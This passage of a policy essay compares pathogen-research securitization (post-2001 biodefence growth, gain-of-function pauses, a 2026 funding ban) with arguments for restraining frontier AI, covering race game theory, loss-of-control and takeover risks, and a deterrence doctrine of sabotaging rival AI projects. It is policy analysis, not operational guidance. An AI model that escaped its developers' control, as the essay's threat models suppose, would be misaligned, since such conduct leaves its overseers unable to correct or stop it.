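| Federal spending on preventing and defending against biological weapons | $1.3 billion (fiscal 2001) | $7.2 billion (fiscal 2004) |
| State public health BSL-3 laboratories | 69 (2001) | 139 (2003) |
| BSL-3 laboratories registered with the CDC for select agents | 415 (2004) | 1,362 (2008) |
| People the CDC had cleared to work with select agents | 8,335 (2004) | 10,365 (2008) |

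*Avoiding the Plague*, published by the defence think tank CSBA, puts the increase in spending by 2007 at about 330 percent after inflation. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, less than 2 percent of the money since 2001 had gone to preventing states and terrorists from getting biological weapons.

Part of the jump in the number of laboratories after 2004 may have come from existing laboratories registering for the first time under new regulations that took effect in 2005. But the number still rose by about 74 percent between 2005 and 2008. GAO noted in a later report that the expansion had begun in the 1990s and accelerated after the attack. The number of laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest level, where scientists handle viruses such as Ebola, also grew. For most of the previous 50 years, only two American institutions had run such laboratories. By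 June 2009, seven were operating and six more were planned or under construction.

Nobody had decided that the country needed this many high-containment laboratories. Each agency judged its own needs and asked Congress for money, and the Government Accountability Office found no agency responsible for assessing their combined risk. It concluded that no one could tell whether the country already had more of these laboratories than it needed, or more than it could run safely.

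In August 2008 the FBI announced that the sole culprit in the 2001 anthrax attacks was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence institute. Ivins had killed himself a few days earlier, so the case never went to trial, and in 2011 a National Academies panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacks came from inside the defence programme. The government responded to the attacks by giving more people access to the same kind of material, though FBI checks may have made each person a smaller risk. GAO reported that agencies had set up programmes to judge the reliability of laboratory staff, but that nobody had evaluated whether these programmes worked.

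A reasonable defence of the expansion is that much of the money labelled as security spending was for public health. Some scientists complained that biodefence was drawing money and staff away from other research. But Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, counted $78.8 billion of civilian biodefence funding from 2001 to 2014, including the budget request for the final year, and only $13.9 billion of it was for programmes concerned with biodefence alone. The rest also paid for work that helps against natural outbreaks, such as hospital preparedness and basic research on infectious disease.

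### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

The next alarm concerned research that governments themselves had funded. In late 2011 it emerged that two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. The teams wanted to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses. Critics feared that the altered virus could escape or that somebody could copy the experiment from the published papers.

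In December 2011, an American government advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details, an unusual request in peacetime biology. The board dropped the request within four months, after the teams had revised their papers. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments in January 2012 and resumed them a year later.

New government rules followed. Under a March 2012 policy, officials would review research that could make certain agents more harmful. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) noted that the government could classify the work or stop funding it if milder precautions were not enough. *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013) reported that scientists working with H5N1 or 14 other agents now had to meet extra conditions for federal funding, but that some advocates of tougher oversight were dissatisfied.

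Pathogen research came under further restrictions in 2014, after a series of laboratory accidents. That summer, the CDC admitted that it had exposed staff to anthrax and had mistakenly shipped dangerous bird flu. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reported that the Government Accountability Office still considered oversight of high-containment laboratories fragmented and dependent on self-policing. In October, the White House paused funding for *gain-of-function* experiments (research that gives a pathogen new abilities) that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous.

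The pause stopped 21 projects at first. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, exempted ten of them after researchers argued that the work was needed for purposes such as vaccines. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case reviews of projects. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation described this as closing a chapter after six years of debate. Officials later allowed Fouchier and Kawaoka to resume their experiments. The government didn't announce this, and the public learned of it from the press in 2019.

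This securitizing move led mainly to riskification. Critics had warned of a possible threat to millions of lives, but officials responded with grant conditions and committees, and the experiments restarted under supervision.

### The ban of 2026

Covid-19 revived the argument because the United States had helped fund research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak began. Many scientists think the virus came from animals, while others suspect a laboratory. The White House issued new rules in May 2024, which the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) described as narrower than an earlier proposal.

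President Trump replaced them before they had much effect. In a May 2025 executive order, he told agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" and his science office to write a new policy. Reason (2025) reported that the office had missed its deadline and that critics of such research worried that nothing would come of the order.

The policy the United States Government (2026) finally issued on 20 July is much stricter than the 2014 pause. It applies to any biological agent instead of a fixed list. Federal agencies may not fund research that is likely enough to produce one of seven outcomes and could cause serious harm to society. The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily, making it resist treatment and recreating an extinct pathogen. Projects that might meet these criteria go to an independent review board. Scientists who discover that their work may already meet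 them must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

Here the government named the research itself as the threat and banned federal support for it. The referent object was still the state, because the policy's purpose is to stop work "posing the greatest risk to our Nation's security". The same document also bans federal funding for life-science research in rival states, which it calls "countries of concern", even when the research is harmless. Companies can continue dangerous work with private money, at least until Congress passes a law. Officials can request a fast review of a project critical to national security, but the ban still applies to it.

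The policy hardly covers AI. Scientists may use software to design a new pathogen if no country or institution of concern takes part, and the restrictions apply once somebody plans to make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of agencies will monitor AI's use in biology. The administration was also promoting that use through its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up American science with AI that has biotechnology as one of its priorities.

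Restricting research also had drawbacks. A Chinese-language report on the US policy on high-risk pathogen research, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), says that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would leave the country less able to respond to future outbreaks.

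Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control, said the new U.S. policy on risky pathogen research could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. A rule against dangerous AI capabilities would probably have the same problem, because someone has to predict what an experiment will produce before it is run.

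### What carries over to AI

Naming pathogens as security threats led to both restrictions and more research. After the anthrax letters, the US government restricted who could hold dangerous agents and paid for many more laboratories to study them. Fear of an attacker brought a large defence programme, while fear of the laboratories brought pauses and bans. This pattern rests on only a few cases, and Covid-19 brought both vaccine money and research bans. Still, it suggests that an AI incident would lead to more restraint if people blamed the developers' own work than if they blamed someone who had misused it.

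Rasmussen (2026), in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, makes the comparison through satire. Rasmussen, a virologist, imagines virus laboratories that behave like AI companies. Their viruses keep escaping, the laboratories boast of making more dangerous ones, and nobody steps in. Real virologists, Rasmussen writes, must obey institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules. The contrast is mostly fair, but it makes past oversight of virology look stronger than it was. In 2009, according to GAO, no American law provided for federal oversight of all high-containment laboratories.

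Money is part of the reason for the difference. Restricting pathogen research hurts few businesses. In 2008, commercial companies ran only 73 of the 1,362 BSL-3 laboratories registered with the CDC, and governments and universities ran most of the others. Because much gain-of-function research depends on federal grants, officials could stop much of it by withholding them. Private investors and customers pay for frontier AI, so withholding grants would hardly affect it. A government would need powers over private companies, which could afford to oppose the restrictions.

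Armed forces also want AI far more than they want biological weapons. When President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, his advisers thought they had little military value for a country with nuclear weapons, because they act slowly and can infect the side that uses them. That made it easier for the United States to join the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them. AI already helps soldiers with routine tasks such as analysing battlefield data, so commanders who gave it up would notice the loss immediately.

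Physical control is the one respect in which AI may be easier to restrict than pathogens, at least at first. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, and data centres are much easier to find than a freezer of pathogen samples. GAO found that laboratories had difficulty keeping track of their pathogen stocks. One reason is that a pathogen can be grown from a sample so small that nobody would notice it was missing. Once a company has trained a model, however, AI loses this advantage, because a thief can copy the weights without removing anything and run the copy on far fewer chips than the training required. People who want to regulate AI the way governments regulate pathogens therefore have a stronger case for controls on training than for controls on possession.

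Orders for synthetic DNA are another point at which both dangers can be controlled. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who signed a letter asking Congress to require screening of these orders, because AI could help non-experts make a biological weapon. Screening could stop an attacker regardless of which model had helped with the design. It would also put the new legal burden on companies that sell DNA rather than those that sell AI.

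Scientists need dangerous pathogens to test vaccines and drugs, which is why biodefence expanded after 2001. Smallpox was gone by 1980, yet the United States and Russia still keep the last official stocks of the virus, partly for research on countermeasures. But doctors treat anthrax with antibiotics, so a government can pay for the treatment and still ban experiments that make the germ more dangerous, as the 2026 policy tries to do.

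That line is harder to draw with AI. A model that is better at finding weaknesses in a water utility's software for engineers to fix is also better at finding weaknesses to attack. A government that relied on such models for defence would be building more of what it had named as the threat.

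## National-security arguments for holding AI back

A government can argue for holding AI back without putting humanity first, by naming AI itself as the threat and keeping its own state as the referent object. The American government made a similar argument in July 2026, when it banned funding for dangerous pathogen research in the name of national security. Officials whose job is to protect one country may find this argument easier to accept than an appeal on behalf of humanity.

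Nathan Sears thought that appeals to national security and to humanity's survival were equivalent, because no nation can outlive humanity. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) show how a government could agree with Sears and still build the dangerous technology. In their example, American officials close to developing superintelligence see a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. They see a 20 percent chance that, if they stop, China will go ahead and either lose control itself or gain the power to dominate the United States. Officials who consider those outcomes equally bad will build the superintelligence. To change their minds, someone would have to show that racing endangers the United States more than it protects it.

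Governments have accepted an argument like this before. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting their defences against ballistic missiles to two sites each. A country that could shoot down incoming missiles might feel free to strike first, so its rival would build more missiles or consider attacking sooner. Each government therefore gave up some protection against nuclear attack to make itself safer. The limits lasted 30 years, but missile defence remained tempting. President Reagan proposed a vast new system in 1983, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

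### How a race could endanger the country that wins it

Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Futerman, of the University of Oxford, start from two assumptions held by people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a *decisive military advantage*, meaning that it could overpower any state without superintelligence. This would require a way to stop a nuclear power from retaliating and a sudden leap in ability, since rivals could match gradual gains. The second is that governments act rationally, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. The case for racing depends on these assumptions, but Katzke and Futerman argue that, if they hold, racing threatens the United States itself in three ways.

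The most immediate danger is war. If an American project could disable China's nuclear deterrent, Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope the war stayed limited. In a war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, players who had fallen behind regularly resorted to military conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

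The United States could avoid this danger if China did not understand what superintelligence could do, but then China would not be racing. It could try to hide the project, but the data centres, their power use and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Chinese leaders might also hold off from attacking because they expected to win, but the race would then be so close that American developers would have no time to spare for safety. Aschenbrenner's sympathizers hoped to use part of a long American lead to make superintelligence safe. If Katzke and Futerman are right, a lead long enough for that is also long enough to frighten China into attacking.

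Chinese spies could erase the American lead by stealing the model's weights. Better security would not solve the problem, because if China couldn't steal the weights, it would have more reason to use force.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the racers' own assumptions imply that developers are more likely to lose control of a superintelligence and that the consequences would be worse, though they do not estimate the probability. A system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. A sudden leap in ability would leave little time to develop new controls, and a race would draw researchers away from that work.

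Even a superintelligence that obeyed its operators would threaten the American system of government. The few officials or executives who controlled it would have the same advantage over the rest of the country as the country had over its rivals, and could stage a coup that nobody could resist. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win partly to preserve democracy. Katzke and Futerman reply that a hurried, secret project is a poor way to protect democracy.

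The dangers come one after another, so the chances of getting past each one have to be multiplied together. A country with an 80 percent chance of getting past each danger it reached would have only about an even chance of getting past all of them.

### When holding back pays

People who think a race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is better described as a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. They illustrate this with invented payoffs, shown here with the American payoff first.

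| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose American officials think the probability that China will hold back is *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to the United States on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect ways of checking on a rival could be enough.

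The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, American officials would need to think China more likely than not to hold back to justify holding back themselves. If it were above 10, they would do better to race no matter what China did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma after all. Katzke and Futerman's underlying claim is that winning would be so dangerous that the payoff must be low.

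Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model an AI race mathematically in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and explain the model in an essay, *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven. A missile mainly harms the enemy, but an uncontrolled superintelligence would also harm its developer, and the model allows that harm to be greater than the benefit of winning.

In a much simpler version, a safe win is worth 1, losing control is worth −*C*, holding back is worth 0, and *q* is the probability that a country that races loses control. Racing is then worth (1 − *q*) − *qC*, which is negative when *C* is greater than (1 − *q*)/*q*. If *q* is 10 percent, racing is worse than holding back only when losing control is more than 9 times as bad as winning is good. If *q* is 1 percent, it has to be more than 99 times as bad. Two advisers who agree about how terrible an uncontrolled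 superintelligence would be could therefore give a president opposite advice because they disagree about *q*. This version leaves out what a country loses by holding back if its rival keeps going.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the major powers still behave as if the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks. They think fear of losing control is growing, but much of their evidence dates from 2023, including President Biden's since-revoked executive order.

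### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang 2025) names rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI as threats to national security, and proposes using the threat of attack to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose report discussed China at length. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a data company with military contracts, when the paper was published.

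*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly spoiling training runs and could go as far as bombing data centres. Rivals have a reason to act whether or not they expect the state to keep control of its AI, because an AI that escapes control endangers everyone and an AI under control endangers every other state. The threat of sabotage should therefore deter governments from making the attempt.

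Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the AI powers are already in this position, because data centres are fairly easy to sabotage. To keep the arrangement stable, they want governments to tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities and let outsiders see some of what happens inside them. The United States would have to accept these limits on its own projects as well as impose them on China's.

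The strategy's other two parts are nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation is meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. Governments would track advanced chips and help protect model weights, and companies would block malicious requests, much as DNA suppliers screen orders for known pathogens. Competitiveness means making chips at home, buying AI-enabled weapons and building AI into military command.

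The strategy therefore rules out a bid for total dominance but encourages a great deal of military AI short of that. Even its restraints on AI require new weapons, since Hendrycks and colleagues list preparing cyberattacks on AI data centres among the technical tasks. Chinese officials who saw the United States doing all this might find it hard to distinguish from a bid for dominance.

Politicians have similarly combined restraint and competition. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, four American senators proposed federal oversight of frontier model development while promising to keep the industry ahead of foreign adversaries.

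### Why a half-informed government may be the most dangerous

Both papers address governments that understand superintelligence well. Futerman has since argued that a moderate understanding may be worse than either very little understanding or a great deal of it. He describes three ways governments might come to slow AI, each of which depends on how much officials know.

If officials know little about superintelligence, ordinary politics could still slow its development. People worried about jobs, children's safety, deepfakes or fraud could form a coalition strong enough to win regulation. Such a coalition may care more about how companies use AI than about what they develop, so its rules might do less to slow research. The coalition would also struggle if officials had already convinced the country that it was in a race for survival, although economic worries defeated emergency Covid-19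 measures in some American states.

Governments could also slow AI because they fear AI itself. A warning shot might cause this fear, or a president might become frightened without one. Officials would not need to be sure that superintelligence was close. The British government set up an institute to test AI while such fears were still only one influence on its policy. Slowing AI for this reason also becomes much harder once officials see the issue mainly as a contest with China.

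Finally, officials who fully understood superintelligence might hold back for national-security reasons, through either a verified agreement or a deterrence scheme such as MAIM.

In Futerman's "valley of doom", just short of this full understanding, officials know enough to want the military advantage but haven't recognized the danger to themselves. They race for that advantage, and security arguments override the public's other worries. If this is right, people who warn officials about the power of future AI could make things worse by persuading them only halfway.

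RAND's Two Moonshots exercise offers some support, since players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted to bypass normal government process. But Futerman's scale combines how much officials know with what they consider the threat, and he accepts that this muddles the idea of awareness. Aschenbrenner understood superintelligence better than most officials and still wanted to race. If a government counts as fully aware only once it decides to hold back, the claim that full awareness leads to restraint is true by definition. Futerman also considers the national-security route fragile.

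### Doubts about the premises

The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is weakest if superintelligence would bring a large military advantage that falls short of a decisive one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this possibility "subnuclear dominance". One of their examples is an AI cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure but leave its nuclear missiles working. Many governments would want such a weapon, and pursuing it would be much less dangerous than pursuing a decisive advantage, because rivals that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons would have less reason to risk a war to prevent it.

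Katzke and Futerman's argument also gives governments little reason to slow down if AI progress is gradual. They accept that if AI spread slowly through economies, other states could keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. They conclude that there would then be no reason to race to superintelligence, but governments compete for smaller advantages too. Terrorists could still misuse AI, and developers could still lose control of it, so the case for restraint would have to rest on those dangers instead.

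The arguments in both papers also depend on states being able to detect each other's projects. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to require enormous data centres that satellites could see. They admit that this would change if developers could spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips. They also expect such a project to look different from civilian AI. Hendrycks and colleagues undermine this expectation when they write that powerful corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". If the companies that sell chatbots are also trying to build superintelligence, a satellite photograph of a data centre won't show which of the two the data centre is for.

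Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, but MAIM requires it to act beforehand, so it must judge the moment correctly. The Leuven essay points out that nobody has defined precisely where highly capable AI ends and superintelligence begins. A government that struck too early might start a war over a commercial data centre, and one that waited too long might face a superintelligence. Deterrence could also fail if a state put its data centres under a mountain, thought its rival had done so, or doubted that its rival would risk a war.

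Another objection is that only good AI can stop bad AI, so slowing down would help attackers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a version of this argument. It describes a brief "defender's window" in which advanced models can help defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools, and it asks governments to get such models to defenders quickly. OpenAI sells these models, but the argument is a good one. A waterworks would be foolish to refuse a model that could find weaknesses in its software if an attacker might already have a capable one.

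But the argument is a better reason to give defenders early access to models than to build stronger ones. Defenders benefit from having a model before attackers get something similar, and slower progress at the frontier could lengthen that head start. OpenAI itself calls for "pacing the frontier" so that safety keeps up. The argument is weaker still as a response to the risk of losing control of AI, because it depends on somebody having a powerful AI they can trust. If nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, building another one for defence would add to the danger.

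### A rulebook borrowed from reactors and laboratories

Some American proposals would treat AI as a national-security hazard without relying on a decisive advantage or on China's cooperation. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), a short document, proposes regulating AI as the United States regulates nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. It is anonymous, so its political weight is hard to judge.

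Under the framework, federal agencies would have six months to publish a scale of hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards that each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It is based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards during development. They would deal only with national security and would have no authority over business decisions or content moderation.

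AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would face stricter rules. It would need a documented risk assessment and independent testing before use, and contractors would have to report known risks and serious incidents. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks or recklessly ignored warnings could be liable for the harm.

The framework includes no pause in development, no cap on computing power and no general licence for releasing models. It gives examiners access but no explicit power to stop a training run or block a release. The only clear precondition is that defence AI must be tested before the government may use it. The framework could slow development only indirectly, through the time and money that safeguards take. The effect could still be large if the agencies set a top hazard level whose safeguards no company could meet. But the number of high-containment laboratories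 grew rapidly after 2001 despite the biosafety levels. In securitization theory's terms, the framework is mostly riskification, even though it uses security language.

Several bills in Congress would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) describes three, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The government-technology news site MeriTalk describes a much stricter bill that would impose pauses and prohibitions on development and have an agency oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that violated it could be forced to dissolve, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Of these bills, it most clearly treats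 AI development itself as the threat.

### Rivals, companies and the state's own programmes

A government can hold back its rivals' AI, its own companies' AI or the AI it builds and uses itself. Restraining rivals is politically easiest because most of the burden falls on foreigners. Export controls on chips restrain rivals, as would the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. But such measures don't address the dangers of a country's own projects, and a government can easily combine them with building faster at home.

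Restraining companies is more disruptive, since it affects customers and investors at home. In June 2026, an action by the American government took two of the country's most capable models offline for 18 days, as Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. A rule that applies only to release would miss some of the danger, because companies could keep using an unreleased model to speed up their own research, which is how Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to arrive. If government agencies also kept using the model, the concentration of power that worries Katzke and Futerman would become more likely.

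*The Manhattan Trap* applies most directly to the state's own programmes, which are the hardest to restrain. Outsiders can inspect a company, but a classified programme relies mostly on its own officials to enforce any limits. Legislators have started by trying to restrict particular uses of AI. *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, describes a bill published in March that would forbid the Defense Department to use AI in three ways, including to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. The bill would not limit the capability of the systems the department could build. Even limits on use meet resistance, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed in February.

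## Whether rival powers could agree that AI is the threat

Washington and Beijing would probably find it easier to agree to hold AI back if both thought it endangered everyone. Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, studied how often great powers had accepted that other dangers threatened everyone. In a doctoral dissertation finished in early 2023, shortly before his death, he argued that macrosecuritization, the framing of a danger as a threat to all humanity, repeatedly fails because great powers fear each other more than they fear the shared danger.

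Scientists, activists and UN officials can declare humanity in danger, but they cannot shut down a country's weapons programme. In Sears's theory, the great powers therefore decide whether the claim succeeds. According to *Nathan Sears*, a tribute by fellow researcher Belfield (2023), Sears counted only the United States, Russia and China as great powers, because only they could destroy humanity.

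Sears defined *macrosecuritization failure* as a case in which someone with a reasonable claim to be heard warns of a threat to humanity's survival and proposes extraordinary action, but states do too little to remove the danger. People who want humanity securitization say that everyone must give up a weapon, but there is usually a rival account, national securitization, whose supporters say that their own country must have it.

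Three conditions decide whether the great powers accept the technology or a rival state as the threat. The first is whether the distribution of power between them is stable, because a government that expects a rival to overtake it will hesitate to give up anything that might prevent this. The second is which domestic securitizing actors have the most influence over the state. In the atomic case, many scientists named the weapon as the threat, while many military leaders named the Soviet Union. The third is what political leaders themselves believe about the danger.

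### The bomb, 1942–1946

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr told Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August that scientists feared a postwar arms race. The two leaders rejected his advice in September and agreed to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how ideas like Bohr's became official policy within months of Hiroshima. Stalin agreed in December 1945 to a UN commission on atomic energy. In March 1946 an American committee, advised by Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make material for bombs. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a tougher version to the commission and told the delegates to choose "between the quick and the dead".

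Under the Baruch Plan, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bombs, would have had to admit inspectors first. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries destroy their bombs first and agree on controls afterwards. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. At the end of December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent, however, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

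All of Sears's conditions were unfavourable. The United States had a monopoly that few experts expected to last. The scientists who wanted international control were well organized, but they were competing with officials who wanted to keep the secret. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, describes Truman as only half persuaded and finds little sign that Stalin ever considered international control.

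Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan faced so many obstacles that no single one explains its failure. By the middle of 1946 the American government had given up whatever hope it had of the plan succeeding. Some supporters had been cynical from the start, and others had backed it for reasons that had little to do with the good of humanity. But a proposal that would normally have seemed naive still became the policy of the only country with the bomb, so it is not absurd to think that powerful states might offer to give up a dangerous technology.

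### Biological weapons, 1968–1972

Sears's second case ended in a treaty. In 1968 Britain proposed banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union at first wanted a single treaty for both, and the United States resisted limits on its biodefence work, according to Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025). President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union later accepted a separate treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

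Conditions for an agreement were much better than in 1946. The Soviet Union was approaching nuclear parity, and Washington and Moscow were already negotiating limits on missiles. Few powerful people in Washington fought to keep biological weapons, which seemed to have little military value. In March 1968 an army test of nerve agent apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah, and the anger that followed made Congress look harder at chemical and biological weapons.

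The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. Soviet officials thought inspectors would be spies, while American officials doubted that inspectors would find a hidden Soviet programme. The Soviet government expanded its secret programme after signing the convention, until it was the largest in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat.

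Belfield questions whether the Biological Weapons Convention was a success. It helped end the American programme permanently and made biological weapons disreputable. But the Soviet government publicly accepted the claim of a shared threat while secretly acting against it. If the United States and China agreed to stop training more capable AI models, each would need a way to verify that the other had stopped.

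### AI and the wider record

Sears begins his study of AI in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how advanced AI could end human control of the future. National securitization soon became more prominent. In 2017 China adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Sears classed AI among the failures, but his study ended before the 2023 statement on extinction risk and before an American and a Chinese president discussed superintelligence.

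He also looked more briefly at other dangers. Of the ten cases, including the three main ones, four were at least partial successes.

| Danger | Result in Sears's study | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Partial success | Signed the 1968 Nonproliferation Treaty; nine states have the bomb today |
| Biological weapons | Partial success | Signed the 1972 convention; the Soviet Union cheated |
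| Ozone hole | Partial success | Phased out the chemicals responsible under a 1987 treaty |
| Nuclear winter | Partial success | Reagan and Gorbachev rejected the idea of winning a nuclear war and began cutting arsenals |
| International control of atomic energy | Failure | Rejected each other's plans in 1946 |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | Failure | 122 states backed a 2017 treaty; no nuclear-armed state joined |
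| Global warming | Failure | Signed agreements while emissions kept rising |
| Climate emergency | Failure | Many parliaments declared one; few took emergency measures |
| Biodiversity loss | Failure | Agreed a 1992 convention that the United States never ratified |
| AI | Failure as of early 2023 | Adopted national strategies to compete |

In three of the four partial successes, the great powers gave up little. Manufacturers could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, biological weapons had few military uses, and the Nonproliferation Treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their bombs. Perhaps governments talk about humanity when an agreement demands little of them, and about national survival when it demands more. If so, how people frame a threat may have less influence than Sears thought.

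Research on nuclear winter provides some evidence in his favour. In the 1980s American and Soviet scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause worldwide famine. Gorbachev later said this research had influenced him, and he gave up weapons that his generals valued. But the Soviet economy could also barely afford the arms race, so it is hard to say how much the research mattered.

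Futerman, who has applied Sears's theory to AI, thinks AI should be easier to macrosecuritize than climate change. A halt to frontier training would disrupt far fewer people than giving up fossil fuels. AI companies have also said publicly that their products could threaten humanity, so denying it later would be awkward, whereas oil companies spent years disputing climate science. But if the balance of power depends on AI, a government would give up more by halting training than it did by replacing the gases in refrigerators.

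### Is failure true by definition?

Futerman has argued that national securitization is "definitionally" dangerous. The argument is that if national securitization causes macrosecuritization failure, and that failure means states did too little about the threat, then national securitization leaves people in more danger. A critic objected that nobody can prove a fact about the world with a definition, and that building the bad result into the word "failure" would confuse any discussion.

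Futerman admitted that he had worded the point badly. He replied that people should dispute whether national securitization causes the failure, which is a question about history. He also conceded that the definition is imprecise, since he could imagine states dealing with a threat effectively without accepting that it endangered humanity.

The reply avoids circularity, but the historical claim now has to be proved from about ten cases, which Sears classified knowing how each had ended. It would be better to ask separately whether the great powers accepted that the danger threatened humanity and whether they did enough about it, because the answers sometimes differ. The Soviet Union endorsed the claim that biological weapons threatened humanity and then built more of them. In the year it endorsed that claim, it also signed the treaty limiting missile defences. Belfield suggests this treaty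 as a further case of great powers cooperating, but the reasoning behind it was mostly about each side's own security.

Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, goes further and argues that security for humanity will succeed only if states present it as in their own national interest. If this is right, an American president would not have to choose between the two accounts, and could tell the Senate that an agreement with China protects Americans and tell the United Nations that it protects everyone. But the argument from national interest could stop working as soon as one side thought it could win.

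### What a crisis adds

The Cuban Missile Crisis is the best-known case of two rivals frightening each other into cooperation. For 13 days in October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. During the crisis, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters.

The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline". In August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. John F. Kennedy had prepared Americans for the treaty with a speech about both countries' interest in avoiding war. In securitization terms, he was asking his audience to see nuclear war as the threat, and the Soviet Union as a partner in preventing it as well as an enemy.

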